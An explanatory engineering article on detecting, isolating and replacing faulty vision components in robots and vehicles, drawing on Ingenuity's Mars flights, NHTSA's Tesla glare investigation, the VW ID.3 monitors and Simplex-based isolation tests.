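# Fault-tolerant design for AI perception: how vision components are isolated, switched off and replaced when they misbehave

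## What does it mean for a vision component to misbehave?

Fault-tolerant design means building a system that keeps working, or at least does no harm, when one of its parts fails. Engineers developed most of its methods for computers, aircraft and industrial plant. Robots, driverless vehicles and AI models that take in images now depend on a different sort of part, the perception component, which turns raw sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Very often this component is learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer wrote. A learned component can fail with no outward sign. The designer needs a way to detect the failure, isolate the component, run the system on something simpler, and restore the component once it works again.

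### A lost picture on Mars

On 22 May 2021 Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with NASA's Perseverance rover, made its sixth flight. Near the end of a 150-metre leg, flying 10 metres up at 4 metres per second, it began to tilt back and forth. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explained why in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity tracked its motion with an inertial measurement unit, a sensor for acceleration and rotation, and adjusted its flight controls 500 times a second. Inertial estimates drift, so a downward-looking camera took 30 pictures a second to correct them. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where familiar surface features should appear, then used the difference between their predicted and actual positions to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position, velocity and attitude.

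About 54 seconds into the flight, one frame was lost, and every later frame carried a wrong timestamp. (The count of one is from Grip's account; according to a 2023 NASA release, several frames were lost.) The helicopter was flying at 4 metres per second and covered some 13 centimetres between frames, so even a small timestamp error mattered. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, which made the helicopter lurch, tilt by more than 20 degrees and draw spikes of power. It still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target.

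Grip credits the stability margin that the designers had built into the flight controller, which could tolerate timing errors, and the rotors, actuators and power system, which met the extra demand. He also credits the designers' decision to exclude camera images from the last phase of descent. They had wanted smooth motion estimates there and had not been thinking of misdated images. Once the software stopped using the images, the oscillation stopped, and the helicopter levelled out and touched down at its design speed.

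None of this used a neural network. Delaune (2021), in *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters*, describes entirely conventional software: one routine picks out corner-like features, another follows them from image to image, a third discards the tracks that do not fit, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for merging noisy measurements) combines the rest with the inertial data. His slides also show that if the navigation computer is lost, the flight computer continues with inertial data alone and lands immediately. On the sixth flight, the navigation computer was running and receiving images, and the helicopter evidently flew on to its planned landing site.

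### Fault, error, failure

The term "camera failure" does not identify where the problem arose. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard vocabulary. A *failure* is the event in which a component's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until an input activates it, and an error can disappear before it does harm, for instance when fresh data overwrites it.

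The vocabulary suits perception because it can describe how problems spread between components. When one component fails, its bad output reaches the next as a fault. On the sixth flight, the original fault was probably an overloaded processor. NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) gives the team's hypothesis that taking 13-megapixel colour photographs used so much computing power that navigation pictures occasionally dropped out of the queue. The error was a mismatch between pictures and timestamps. The image pipeline failed when it passed on the first picture with a wrong timestamp, which was an external fault for the navigation filter. The filter's estimates then went wrong and became a fault for the controller, whose margin kept the aircraft flying.

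Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures of content from failures of timing, and signalled failures from unsignalled ones. Ingenuity's case doesn't fit neatly under either content or timing, since the pictures were good and only their timestamps were wrong. The distinction between signalled and unsignalled failures matters more here. A mechanism that signals failures can itself go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, and if the system acts on it by switching off a working component, the result is a *false trip*. It can also miss a real failure and leave a faulty component in use, which is a *missed fault*.

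### From light to brakes

The running example is a small driverless vehicle that travels at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) and carries a camera, a lidar (a laser range sensor) and a radar. The camera's chip and electronics turn light into a timestamped image. A neural network turns the image into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. Other software combines that list with the lidar and radar measurements and tracks each object over time. A planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering angle and braking force. Each stage uses the previous stage's output even when it is wrong, unless someone has built in a check.

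A vehicle has little time to check a vision component's output. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, and its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/2a, or 100/10, which is 10 metres. That leaves 10 metres, or one second of travel, for everything that has to happen between light reaching the camera and the brakes engaging.

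Vision can go wrong in this vehicle in at least six ways:

- **Missed object.** The list has no entry for a pedestrian who is there, and the planner computes a path for an empty road.
- **Invented object.** The list has an entry for something that is not there, perhaps a reflection or a face on an advertisement. The vehicle brakes hard for nothing, which is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.
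- **Late or mistimed data.** At 10 metres per second, a list that is 200 milliseconds old puts a stationary pedestrian 2 metres further away than she is.
- **Blocked or dazzled camera.** Mud, frost, fog or a low sun removes part of the image.
- **Out-of-distribution input.** The scene is unlike anything in the network's training data.
- **Deliberate attack.** Someone puts up a printed pattern that disrupts the network's output, or has planted a hidden trigger in its training data.

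The list mixes symptoms with causes. Missing an object or detecting one that isn't there is a failure of the network. Dazzle, strange scenes and attacks are faults that cause such failures, and lateness can be either a fault or a failure. Fixing a symptom may leave its cause in place, and one cause can produce several symptoms at once.

NHTSA, the US federal road-safety regulator, is investigating how FSD (Full Self-Driving), Tesla's driver-assistance system, handles glare in an estimated 2.4 million cars. It has nine crashes on file, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is mainly in the function that should detect when the system's own vision has degraded. NHTSA suspects that this function does not detect the problem or warn the driver properly. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that, in the crashes under review, the system did not detect the impaired visibility or gave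 no alert until immediately before impact. These are not yet findings, and the agency was still asking Tesla for data in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July.

"Out-of-distribution" strictly applies to trained models, but hand-written software can also fail when conditions don't match the assumptions in its design, even if no part has broken. This probably ended the flights of Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter. Its designers had planned for flat, pebbly ground with plenty of texture. On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, it was over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after take-off the navigation system could not find enough features to track. In the most likely scenario, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter hit the slope with too much sideways speed,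 and all four rotor blades snapped.

### Why a network is harder than a wire

A camera network can misbehave while its output still looks valid. With mud on the lens, it may return an empty list of objects, just as it does on an empty road. Both lists arrive on time and in the right format, so no one-line check of the output can distinguish them. By contrast, a one-line check can catch a snapped wire or a short to the supply in a position sensor, such as the one on an accelerator pedal. Engineers commonly scale these sensors so that every valid reading lies between about 0.5 and 4.5 volts, which means a snapped wire reads 0 volts and a short reads 5, both outside the valid range.

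Misbehaviour is hard to define for a vision component because nobody has a complete specification to compare its output with. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed either when it departs from its specification or when the specification does not adequately describe the intended function. No one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network instead. A collection of labelled pictures takes the place of a specification, but it gives the right output only for the cases it includes. A network can therefore run exactly as built, on working hardware, and still miss a child in a dinosaur costume. It is debatable whether that is a fault, but a fault-tolerant design has to cope with it either way.

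The confidence score looks like a remedy, and it helps less than one would hope. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each class that it covers and converts the scores into numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, with raw scores of 1, 2 and 8, the formula gives "car" a confidence of 0.997. That number measures the lead of one class over the other two. An overturned boat trailer could produce the same scores, because the formula has no option for "none of these" unless the designers add one. Engineers can calibrate a network so that about nine in ten objects with a score of 0.9 are labelled correctly, but the calibration holds for data like the data they used. It can fail on the strange inputs for which the score would be most useful.

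Even a reliable confidence score may never reach the planner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, identifies the main limitation of perception as uncertainty that "may be miscalibrated or lost across interfaces". For example, if the network outputs "car, 0.55" and the next stage keeps everything above 0.5, the planner may receive only "car". The survey describes gradual sensor faults as particularly difficult because the outputs stay plausible while accuracy and safety margins shrink. When a lens hazes over during a month, for instance, there is no single moment at which to raise an alarm.

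### Four steps

A fault-tolerant system handles such faults in four steps: detect, isolate, take over, restore. Suppose the example vehicle turns west in the evening and the sun whites out half the image. A *runtime monitor*, a separate check that runs during operation, finds that the lidar is measuring an obstacle missing from the camera network's list. The planner then stops using that list. This *isolation* keeps the bad data from falsifying or diluting what the other sensors supply. A *fallback*, a simpler component or behaviour, takes over, and in this case the vehicle drives more slowly on lidar and radar alone. In the Simplex architecture, a well-known pattern, a small trusted module makes this switch. Once the vehicle has turned north and the camera network's list has agreed with the lidar for long enough, the system restores the camera network.

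Authors divide the sequence differently. Avižienis and colleagues split fault tolerance into error detection and system recovery, while *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has six stages, including separate ones for estimation, containment and degradation. Four stages are enough to show what Ingenuity lacked. On its sixth flight, nothing detected or corrected the bad timestamps. The isolation came from the flight plan, which stopped using the camera near the ground whether or not it was working. The fallback was the inertial estimate, which had little time to drift before touchdown. NASA then added the missing step, a software update to detect and correct timestamps that no longer matched the pictures. NASA says the fix worked well for 46 flights. On the 53rd flight, in July 2023, the helicopter lost more pictures than the patch allowed for, and a contingency program called LAND_NOW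 landed it immediately.

### Three ways to fail acceptably

Engineers use the labels *fail-safe*, *fail-degraded* and *fail-operational* to describe what a system should still be able to do after a fault, but they have used them loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found many papers on automated driving that use the labels without defining them, and others whose definitions conflict. Depending on the paper, a fail-operational vehicle may be one that keeps operating normally after a fault or one that keeps just enough function to reach a stop.

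Their own definitions use three quantities. Let f be a combination of one or more faults, and let a *safe state* be one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The operability o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The available performance p_a(f) is what the system can still deliver under f, and the nominal performance p_nom is what it is expected to deliver without faults.

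| Regime | Condition | The example vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) ≥ p_nom | The radar dies; camera and lidar suffice for every trip at full speed |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) < p_nom | The camera network is off; the vehicle drives on, more slowly |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | Camera and lidar are both off; the vehicle pulls over and stops |
| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The camera network misses pedestrians and no check catches it |

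Ingenuity's 53rd flight fits the fail-safe row because the Mars helicopter aborted its mission and entered a well-defined condition. Its sixth flight is harder to classify. The helicopter finished its route with degraded control, which could count as fail-degraded, but only if swings of more than 20 degrees in flight are a state without unreasonable risk.

Because the regime belongs to a fault combination, the same vehicle can fall into all four rows. The claim "our vehicle is fail-operational" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the faults. According to Stolte and colleagues, one uncovered combination is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. Ten distinct faults, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations.

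The regime also depends on where one draws the system boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors. A motor that goes limp when it fails is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the application requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply only part of it but still enough to drive safely. Similarly, switching off a camera network may leave the network in a safe state, but whether the vehicle is safe depends on what the lidar, radar and planner can do without it.

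The scheme fits learned components less well than it fits motors. Stolte and colleagues presume that the system is sufficiently specified and that its designers have fully considered the limits of the technology. A neural network that processes camera images meets neither condition. They also ask whether anyone can divide the faults of a complex system into separate items. This is easy enough for lidar faults such as a dead laser or a severed cable, but a network's faults include every scene it would misread, and the vehicle's designer has no list of those scenes.

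## How can a system tell that its vision is failing?

The example vehicle is fail-unsafe when its camera network misses pedestrians and no check catches the error. The runtime monitor has to provide that check without having the pedestrians' true positions. If it had them, the vehicle wouldn't need the network. The monitor therefore relies on indirect signs of failure, which can come from the input image, the network's internal values, the object list over several frames, or the output of other sensors.

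### Measuring the picture

The monitors that need the least computation measure the raw image and don't use the network at all. In an ordinary 8-bit picture, each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255. A pixel at 255 has usually received more light than it can record, so the number of such pixels is a rough measure of glare. To measure sharpness, the monitor subtracts the average brightness of each pixel's four neighbours from the pixel's own brightness. Edges produce large differences, which shrink towards zero when fog or a hazy lens softens the picture. Mud on the lens stays in the same place in the picture while the road moves past, so a patch that hardly changes over several seconds of driving is probably on the lens. It may also be the vehicle's own bonnet, which the designers can mask out. If each frame carries a counter, a gap in the count shows that a frame was lost, which is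 how the trouble began on Ingenuity's sixth flight.

Any measure taken over the whole picture can miss a fault that hides a small object. Suppose the camera has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a field of view of about 90 degrees. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, standing 20 metres away, covers roughly 85 by 25 pixels, or 0.1 per cent of the picture. A patch of glare just large enough to hide her would not trip an alarm set at 5 per cent. Designers can divide the picture into tiles and check each one separately, but this will cause more false alarms, because headlamps, white lorries and wet tarmac also saturate small areas.

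Picture quality is also an imperfect measure of whether the system can interpret a scene. A night scene that is mostly black may still be readable. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, NHTSA defines reduced visibility by its effect, as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. A sharp, well-exposed picture of an overturned boat trailer passes every quality check, but the network may fail to identify the trailer.

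### Measuring strangeness

The boat trailer is a job for an out-of-distribution score, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. A camera network turns each picture, or each region of it, into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers called features, and its last layer computes the class scores from them. After training, the designers record the features of many familiar examples. During operation the monitor computes how far the new features, h, lie from the nearest class:

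D²(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. D is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly differ.

Suppose a single class has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a new object lies 3 units from the average on both. The first feature contributes (3/1)² = 9 and the second (3/3)² = 1, so D² is 10. If the features follow bell curves, about 95 per cent of familiar objects score below 6 and fewer than one in a hundred reach 10. A monitor with a threshold of 6 would flag the new object.

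Unlike the confidence score, this measure can show that an object is far from every class, so it could detect the boat trailer. It would miss the trailer if the measured distance were small, which is possible because the network learned features for separating cars from pedestrians and cyclists and had no training that required it to tell cars from boat trailers. If the network has discarded the details that distinguish the trailer, a monitor that uses the same features cannot recover them.

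Researchers commonly grade such scores on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1. Guérin and co-authors have raised the doubt that this tests the wrong thing. The vehicle needs to know whether the network is wrong, and a network can be right about a strange picture and wrong about an ordinary one. Some invented figures for 1,000 scenes make the point:

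| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene | 70 | 30 |
| Familiar scene | 880 | 20 |

A monitor with a perfect AUROC of 1 flags all 100 unfamiliar scenes and nothing else. Seventy of those alarms are false, because the network handles the scenes correctly, and the monitor misses 20 of the network's 50 errors. The alarms are still informative, since the network is wrong in 30 per cent of the flagged scenes and about 2 per cent of the others. An alarm is therefore a reason to suspect the network's output, but how strong a reason depends on the network. If engineers retrain the network until it handles most unfamiliar scenes correctly, the same monitor becomes a worse predictor of errors. A team that wants to rely on such a monitor has to test it against the errors of its own network, and a good result on someone else's set of unusual images is not enough.

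### Checking the output over time

A faulty object list often breaks the laws of physics, and a monitor can check for this. If the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the network puts a pedestrian at 20 metres in one frame and 26 metres in the next, she would have to be moving at 180 metres per second. The monitor can also check size. With the camera above, a "pedestrian" 300 pixels tall at 20 metres would be 6 metres high, and is probably on a billboard. A monitor can also flag an error when a car in open view disappears from the list.

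Software that tracks objects or motion produces much of this evidence as a by-product. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, for example, a monitor might have flagged repeated large corrections by the navigation filter as a sign that the images no longer matched their timestamps.

These checks are fast. Five frames take a sixth of a second, during which the example vehicle covers 1.7 metres. They cannot catch a steady error. A network that never detects a pedestrian produces an empty list in every frame, and each empty list is consistent with the one before it. The checks also miss a lens that hazes over during a month, because neighbouring frames differ very little. False trips occur when something really does disappear from view, such as a child who steps behind a parked van that the network has not detected.

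### Comparing sensors

A second sensor can expose the steady error. In the evening-sun example, the lidar measured an obstacle that was missing from the camera network's list. To compare the two sensors, the monitor first converts their measurements to the same coordinates and the same moment. A car crossing the road at 10 metres per second moves a metre in a tenth of a second, so poor timing alone can produce a mismatch. The monitor then pairs objects by position and looks for any left unmatched. It must also allow for normal differences between the sensors, which have different ranges and fields of view. For example, a laser pulse may go straight through a window that shows up clearly in the camera image.

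Two components can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Thick fog blurs the camera's picture and scatters the lidar's light, so both may report an empty road. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. Two camera networks trained on the same pictures can also fail together, even in clear weather.

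A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose the camera puts the nearest obstacle at 35 metres and the lidar puts it at 20. If a radar reports 20.5 metres, and readings within a metre of each other count as agreeing, then the lidar and radar agree and the camera disagrees with both. If at most one of the three is faulty, it must be the camera, because if the lidar were faulty, the camera and radar would both be sound and would agree.

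Each single fault leaves its own pattern, provided that a faulty module always disagrees with a sound one:

| Faulty module | Camera and lidar | Lidar and radar | Camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
| Camera | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Lidar | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Radar | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Camera and lidar | either | disagree | disagree |

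The method breaks down in the last row. If the camera and the lidar fail in the same way and report the same wrong distance, the pattern looks like a faulty radar, and the monitor flags the radar even though it is the only module that works. If they fail in different ways, all three readings disagree. The monitor can then detect that at least two modules are faulty, but not which ones.

Antonante, Carlone and co-authors have applied this kind of reasoning to perception systems under the name *diagnosability*. A system is k-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faulty modules when there are no more than k of them. For comparisons like these, identifying k faults takes at least 2k + 1 modules. With only 2k, half could be faulty and agree with one another while contradicting the working half, and the results would be the same if the other half were faulty instead. Three modules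 can therefore identify one fault, and five can identify two if the system compares enough pairs. The number of modules that can be compared also varies around the vehicle. Where only the camera and the lidar can see, the monitor can detect a fault but can't tell which of the two is faulty.

Evidence of another sort can break such a tie. If a quality check finds the camera's picture saturated at the moment when the camera and the lidar part company, the camera becomes the likelier culprit. This is a good reason to run several kinds of monitor together, even when each is mediocre. (Some designs outvote the odd module without ever naming it, which is a method of isolation more than of diagnosis.)

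### Two monitors in a car park

Aslam, Habib and colleagues built two of these monitors into a Volkswagen ID.3 (*Connected Dependability Cage*, 2026). The Function Monitor checks for disagreement between perception models that use different sensors, and the Anomaly Monitor checks for input unlike the training data.

The Function Monitor compares only objects inside a Safe Zone around the vehicle, which the software computes from the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. Sensors differ in range and field of view, so without this limit a mismatch about a distant car in another lane would set off needless alarms. The monitor compares attributes such as each object's class, distance and size. The permitted differences come from a hazard analysis and risk assessment, the car industry's procedure for working out which malfunctions are dangerous. A majority of the models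 must confirm each object in the zone before the system passes it on.

The Anomaly Monitor works on camera images, and Aslam and colleagues name two methods for it, autoencoders and GANomaly. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar pictures. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the strangeness score. GANomaly is a related method that adds adversarial training, in which two networks learn by competing. The team says the monitor should flag, for example, a cyclist doing a wheelie, which is unusual behaviour from an object of a known class. This example also illustrates Guérin's doubt, since a decent network may well label that cyclist correctly.

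The tests took place in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In one, the team put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model registered a few scattered points and assigned no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised a flag and the vehicle made an emergency stop. In the other test, an actor lay on the ground in front of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged him, the vehicle stopped, and the system recorded the scene. The team then retrained the perception model on the recording. On the second encounter, the model recognised a pedestrian and the monitor raised no flag.

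Both monitors worked as intended, but the results show little about how often they would. Aslam and colleagues claim "extensive vehicle testing" in their abstract, but the evaluation they describe is qualitative and consists of two staged scenarios, so it gives no rate of missed faults or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and had not yet validated the automatic switch to the simpler perception path that is supposed to take over. The Function Monitor also had only two perception models to compare. Without a third to form a majority, it could detect that they disagreed about the poster but could not determine which was right. Stopping was sensible because there was a box in the road whichever model was right.

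The retraining result is weak evidence about other people in other postures, because the model learned from a recording of a person lying in the road and then recognised a person lying in the road. Once the Anomaly Monitor accepts the scene, it no longer triggers the emergency stop, so the ordinary planner has to keep the car from running over the pedestrian.

### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla has had a monitor of this general kind on public roads since mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which the agency is now investigating. FSD relies on cameras alone, and the fallback is the driver, so the monitor works only if it warns the driver early enough to act.

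NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the notice that opened the investigation in October 2024, lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, on 28 November 2023, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported that crash to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

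NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, a step required before the agency can seek a recall, as Reuters noted in a report carried by Malay Mail. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and was examining six more incidents that might be related. The investigation had grown from 2.4 million cars in its first phase to about 3.2 million, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The alleged defect in 2024 was a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility, but by 2026 the agency suspected the monitor itself.

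Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, possibly only by giving an earlier warning. NHTSA is concerned that the system falls short both as first deployed and as updated. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

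Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the monitor detected nothing wrong or warned too late. In each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check on consistency over time might catch a lost vehicle, because the vehicle disappears from the list of detected objects, but the check can't catch one that was never on the list. Radar or lidar might have detected the missing vehicle, but FSD uses neither.

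### What a second costs

In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the length of four intervals in the warning process: from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged, from detection until the driver gets an alert, and from the alert until the system disengages. It also asks for a list of the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

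At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), every second of delay uses up 30 metres of road. With some assumed times, and the same braking of 5 metres per second squared as before, a warning might play out like this:

| Stage | Assumed time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurity visible until recognised | 1 s | 30 m |
| Recognised until driver alerted | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alerted until driver brakes | 1.5 s | 45 m |
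| Braking to a stop | 6 s | 90 m |

The car needs 180 metres to stop, and it covers half of that before anyone brakes. If the alert comes only one second before impact, a driver who takes a second and a half to respond does not brake in time. The last interval in the regulator's list also matters because, if the system disengages one second after the alert, the same driver leaves the car uncontrolled for half a second, or 15 metres.

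NHTSA also asks about two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It requests the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, their classification thresholds, and their counts of true and false positives and negatives. Such requests are typical for trained classifiers, so these monitors are apparently learned components too. If so, they might fail to recognise a kind of glare that their training sets lacked, just as the network they monitor might.

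The four counts matter because poor visibility is rare. Suppose it affects one second of driving in a thousand, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of the bad seconds while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the good ones. Over a million seconds, it catches 950 bad seconds, misses 50 and flags 9,990 good ones, so visibility is actually poor in fewer than one in ten flagged seconds. If customers complain about needless alarms and braking, the company will want to raise the threshold, which increases the number of misses. NHTSA asks about this trade-off for every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and slowdowns in poor visibility.

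An alert can also fail after the classifier has detected a fault. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road or at a phone can easily miss a silent yellow message, and is then as unaware of the fault as if the system had not detected it. NHTSA has asked for the reasons for the change and for any study of its effect on safety. Frequent false alarms are one plausible reason, but Tesla's actual reason is not public.

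Tesla's general position is that the driver is responsible. It has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, on a separate inquiry into traffic violations). This is partly right, because an attentive driver can see fog or a low sun without help from a classifier. But the driver cannot tell when the cameras can no longer see well enough, and only the car can supply that information. NHTSA infers from the reports of the nine crashes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene.

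Tesla's advertising also conflicts with its legal argument. NHTSA quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and one by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to someone who had said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA also records that, on an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the technique works as described, the monitor would have less glare to detect. It would still have to detect fog and dust, because they block light before it reaches the camera.

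Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. Tesla may have supplied them, and it can ask the agency to keep parts confidential. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which covers a crash on 13 October, still lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility investigation. It doesn't report a recall over the alleged defect or that the case has closed.

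## How is a faulty component kept from corrupting the rest?

A monitor takes time to detect a fault and misses some faults altogether. Until the fault is detected, a faulty camera network's software can slow or crash a computer it shares with other programs, its output can be mistaken for good data, and its distance estimates can skew the merged estimate. The barriers that isolate the network therefore have to be in place before a fault occurs and work even when the monitor has detected nothing.

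### Sharing a computer

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) point out in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that a neural network that processes camera images typically runs on Linux with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow and many third-party libraries, whose developers did not follow the practices for safety-critical code. Graphics processors make the network faster on average, but processing time varies a good deal from picture to picture. If the brake controller runs on the same processor, a stray memory write can overwrite the controller's variables, and a picture that takes long to process can delay it.

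A faulty component can be isolated by running it on a second computer, but the added weight, bulk and power consumption may be too much for a small robot. The alternative is a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system and its own share of memory, processor cores and devices. Safety engineers favour the type that runs directly on the hardware, partly because its small code base leaves less to attack.

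Designers can also isolate programs within a single operating system. AUTOSAR (2024), a car-industry partnership that standardises vehicle software, describes memory partitions enforced by a hardware unit. If a program tries to write to another partition's memory, the hardware blocks it and raises an exception. Programs in the same partition are not protected from one another, and software that the designers label "trusted" is exempt, so a camera network should never get that label. Some protection units also monitor only their own processor core, so they don't block writes from other cores or from controllers that copy data directly into memory. Camera images often arrive through such a controller.

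Processor time must be partitioned too. Suppose the brake task needs 2 milliseconds of computing in every 10, and an image task with higher priority should take 5 but takes 9. The brake task then finishes after 11 milliseconds and misses its deadline. A deadline check would flag the brake task, even though the image task caused the delay. AUTOSAR's operating system instead gives each task an execution budget, so it can catch the image task as soon as it exceeds 5 milliseconds. It also limits how long a task may lock a shared resource and how often it may start.

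A watchdog is a hardware timer that resets the computer unless software keeps restarting it. In AUTOSAR's scheme, a supervising program stops restarting the timer if the supervised code reaches its checkpoints too rarely, too often or in the wrong order, or takes too long between two of them. The supervising program measures that interval only when the code reaches the second checkpoint, so this check misses a hang between the two, which the frequency check has to catch. This kind of watchdog cannot detect wrong output, so a network that returns an empty list of objects for a busy street still passes if it reaches every checkpoint on time.

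A reset can also do harm. AUTOSAR has removed the option of restarting one partition alone, and the remaining options range from handling the error inside the component to resetting the whole control unit. If the camera network and the brake controller share that unit, the reset interrupts both. A hypervisor can avoid this. CLARE, the hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used, can shut down a single virtual machine and restore it from a trusted backup.

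### Freedom from interference

The car industry calls this kind of separation *freedom from interference*, a term from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard defines it as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement (quoted in Haworth, 2017, *A question about ISO26262*). In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail.

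The standard rates safety-related software from A to D by how much assurance it needs. When components with different ratings share a computer, developers must either build all of them to the highest rating present or show that the lower-rated ones cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. Only the second option looks practical for a neural network that processes camera images, because nobody has a complete specification for one.

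The standard sorts interference into four groups: memory, timing, execution and the exchange of information. The last group includes messages that arrive late, twice, corrupted or not at all. A false object list that arrives on time and intact fits none of these groups. If the planner then drives towards a pedestrian, the failure has still spread from one component to another, so partitions need to be combined with checks that the data describe the road correctly.

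### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues, most of them at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, tested the separation on two motor-driven machines. Each used a Simplex architecture with its two halves isolated in separate virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network under Linux. The other ran a safety monitor and a simple controller, and only it could drive the motors.

The first machine was a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a motor-driven arm that must keep moving to stop the rod from falling over. The network received the pendulum's state through one port and returned a motor command through another, with no direct access to the sensors or the motor. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checked whether a fresh command had arrived and whether the simple controller could still rebalance the rod from its current state. When the team pushed the rod, the network's commands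 moved it closer to falling. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control.

The controller acts every 4 milliseconds, and in 10,000 samples the trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, leaving a margin of only 24 microseconds in the slowest case. A late command would not necessarily topple the rod, because the monitor would switch when it found no new message. A single bad command is more dangerous because it could, in principle, push the rod beyond recovery before the next check. A monitor that predicted the next state would prevent this, but the team left prediction out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

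The second machine was a rover with a lidar and a camera that drove a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. The safe side controlled the lidar and the motors, and the Linux side had the camera and the internet connection. Two one-way buffers carried data between them. As an obstacle came closer, the safe side capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped the rover. When the team threw a cardboard box into its path, the stop came within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands, and the rover still reached the end without an emergency stop because the safe side slowed it near the walls.

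These tests are better evidence for the switching mechanism than for the isolation. The attack was a multiplier that the team had built in, and nobody tried to break out of the Linux machine. The rover tests also provide little evidence about vision, because the network steered by three lidar distances and the camera only read a QR code at the end of the corridor. The safe side relied on the same lidar, so if it had overestimated distances, both sides would have used the wrong values. Three of the seven authors hold equity in Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

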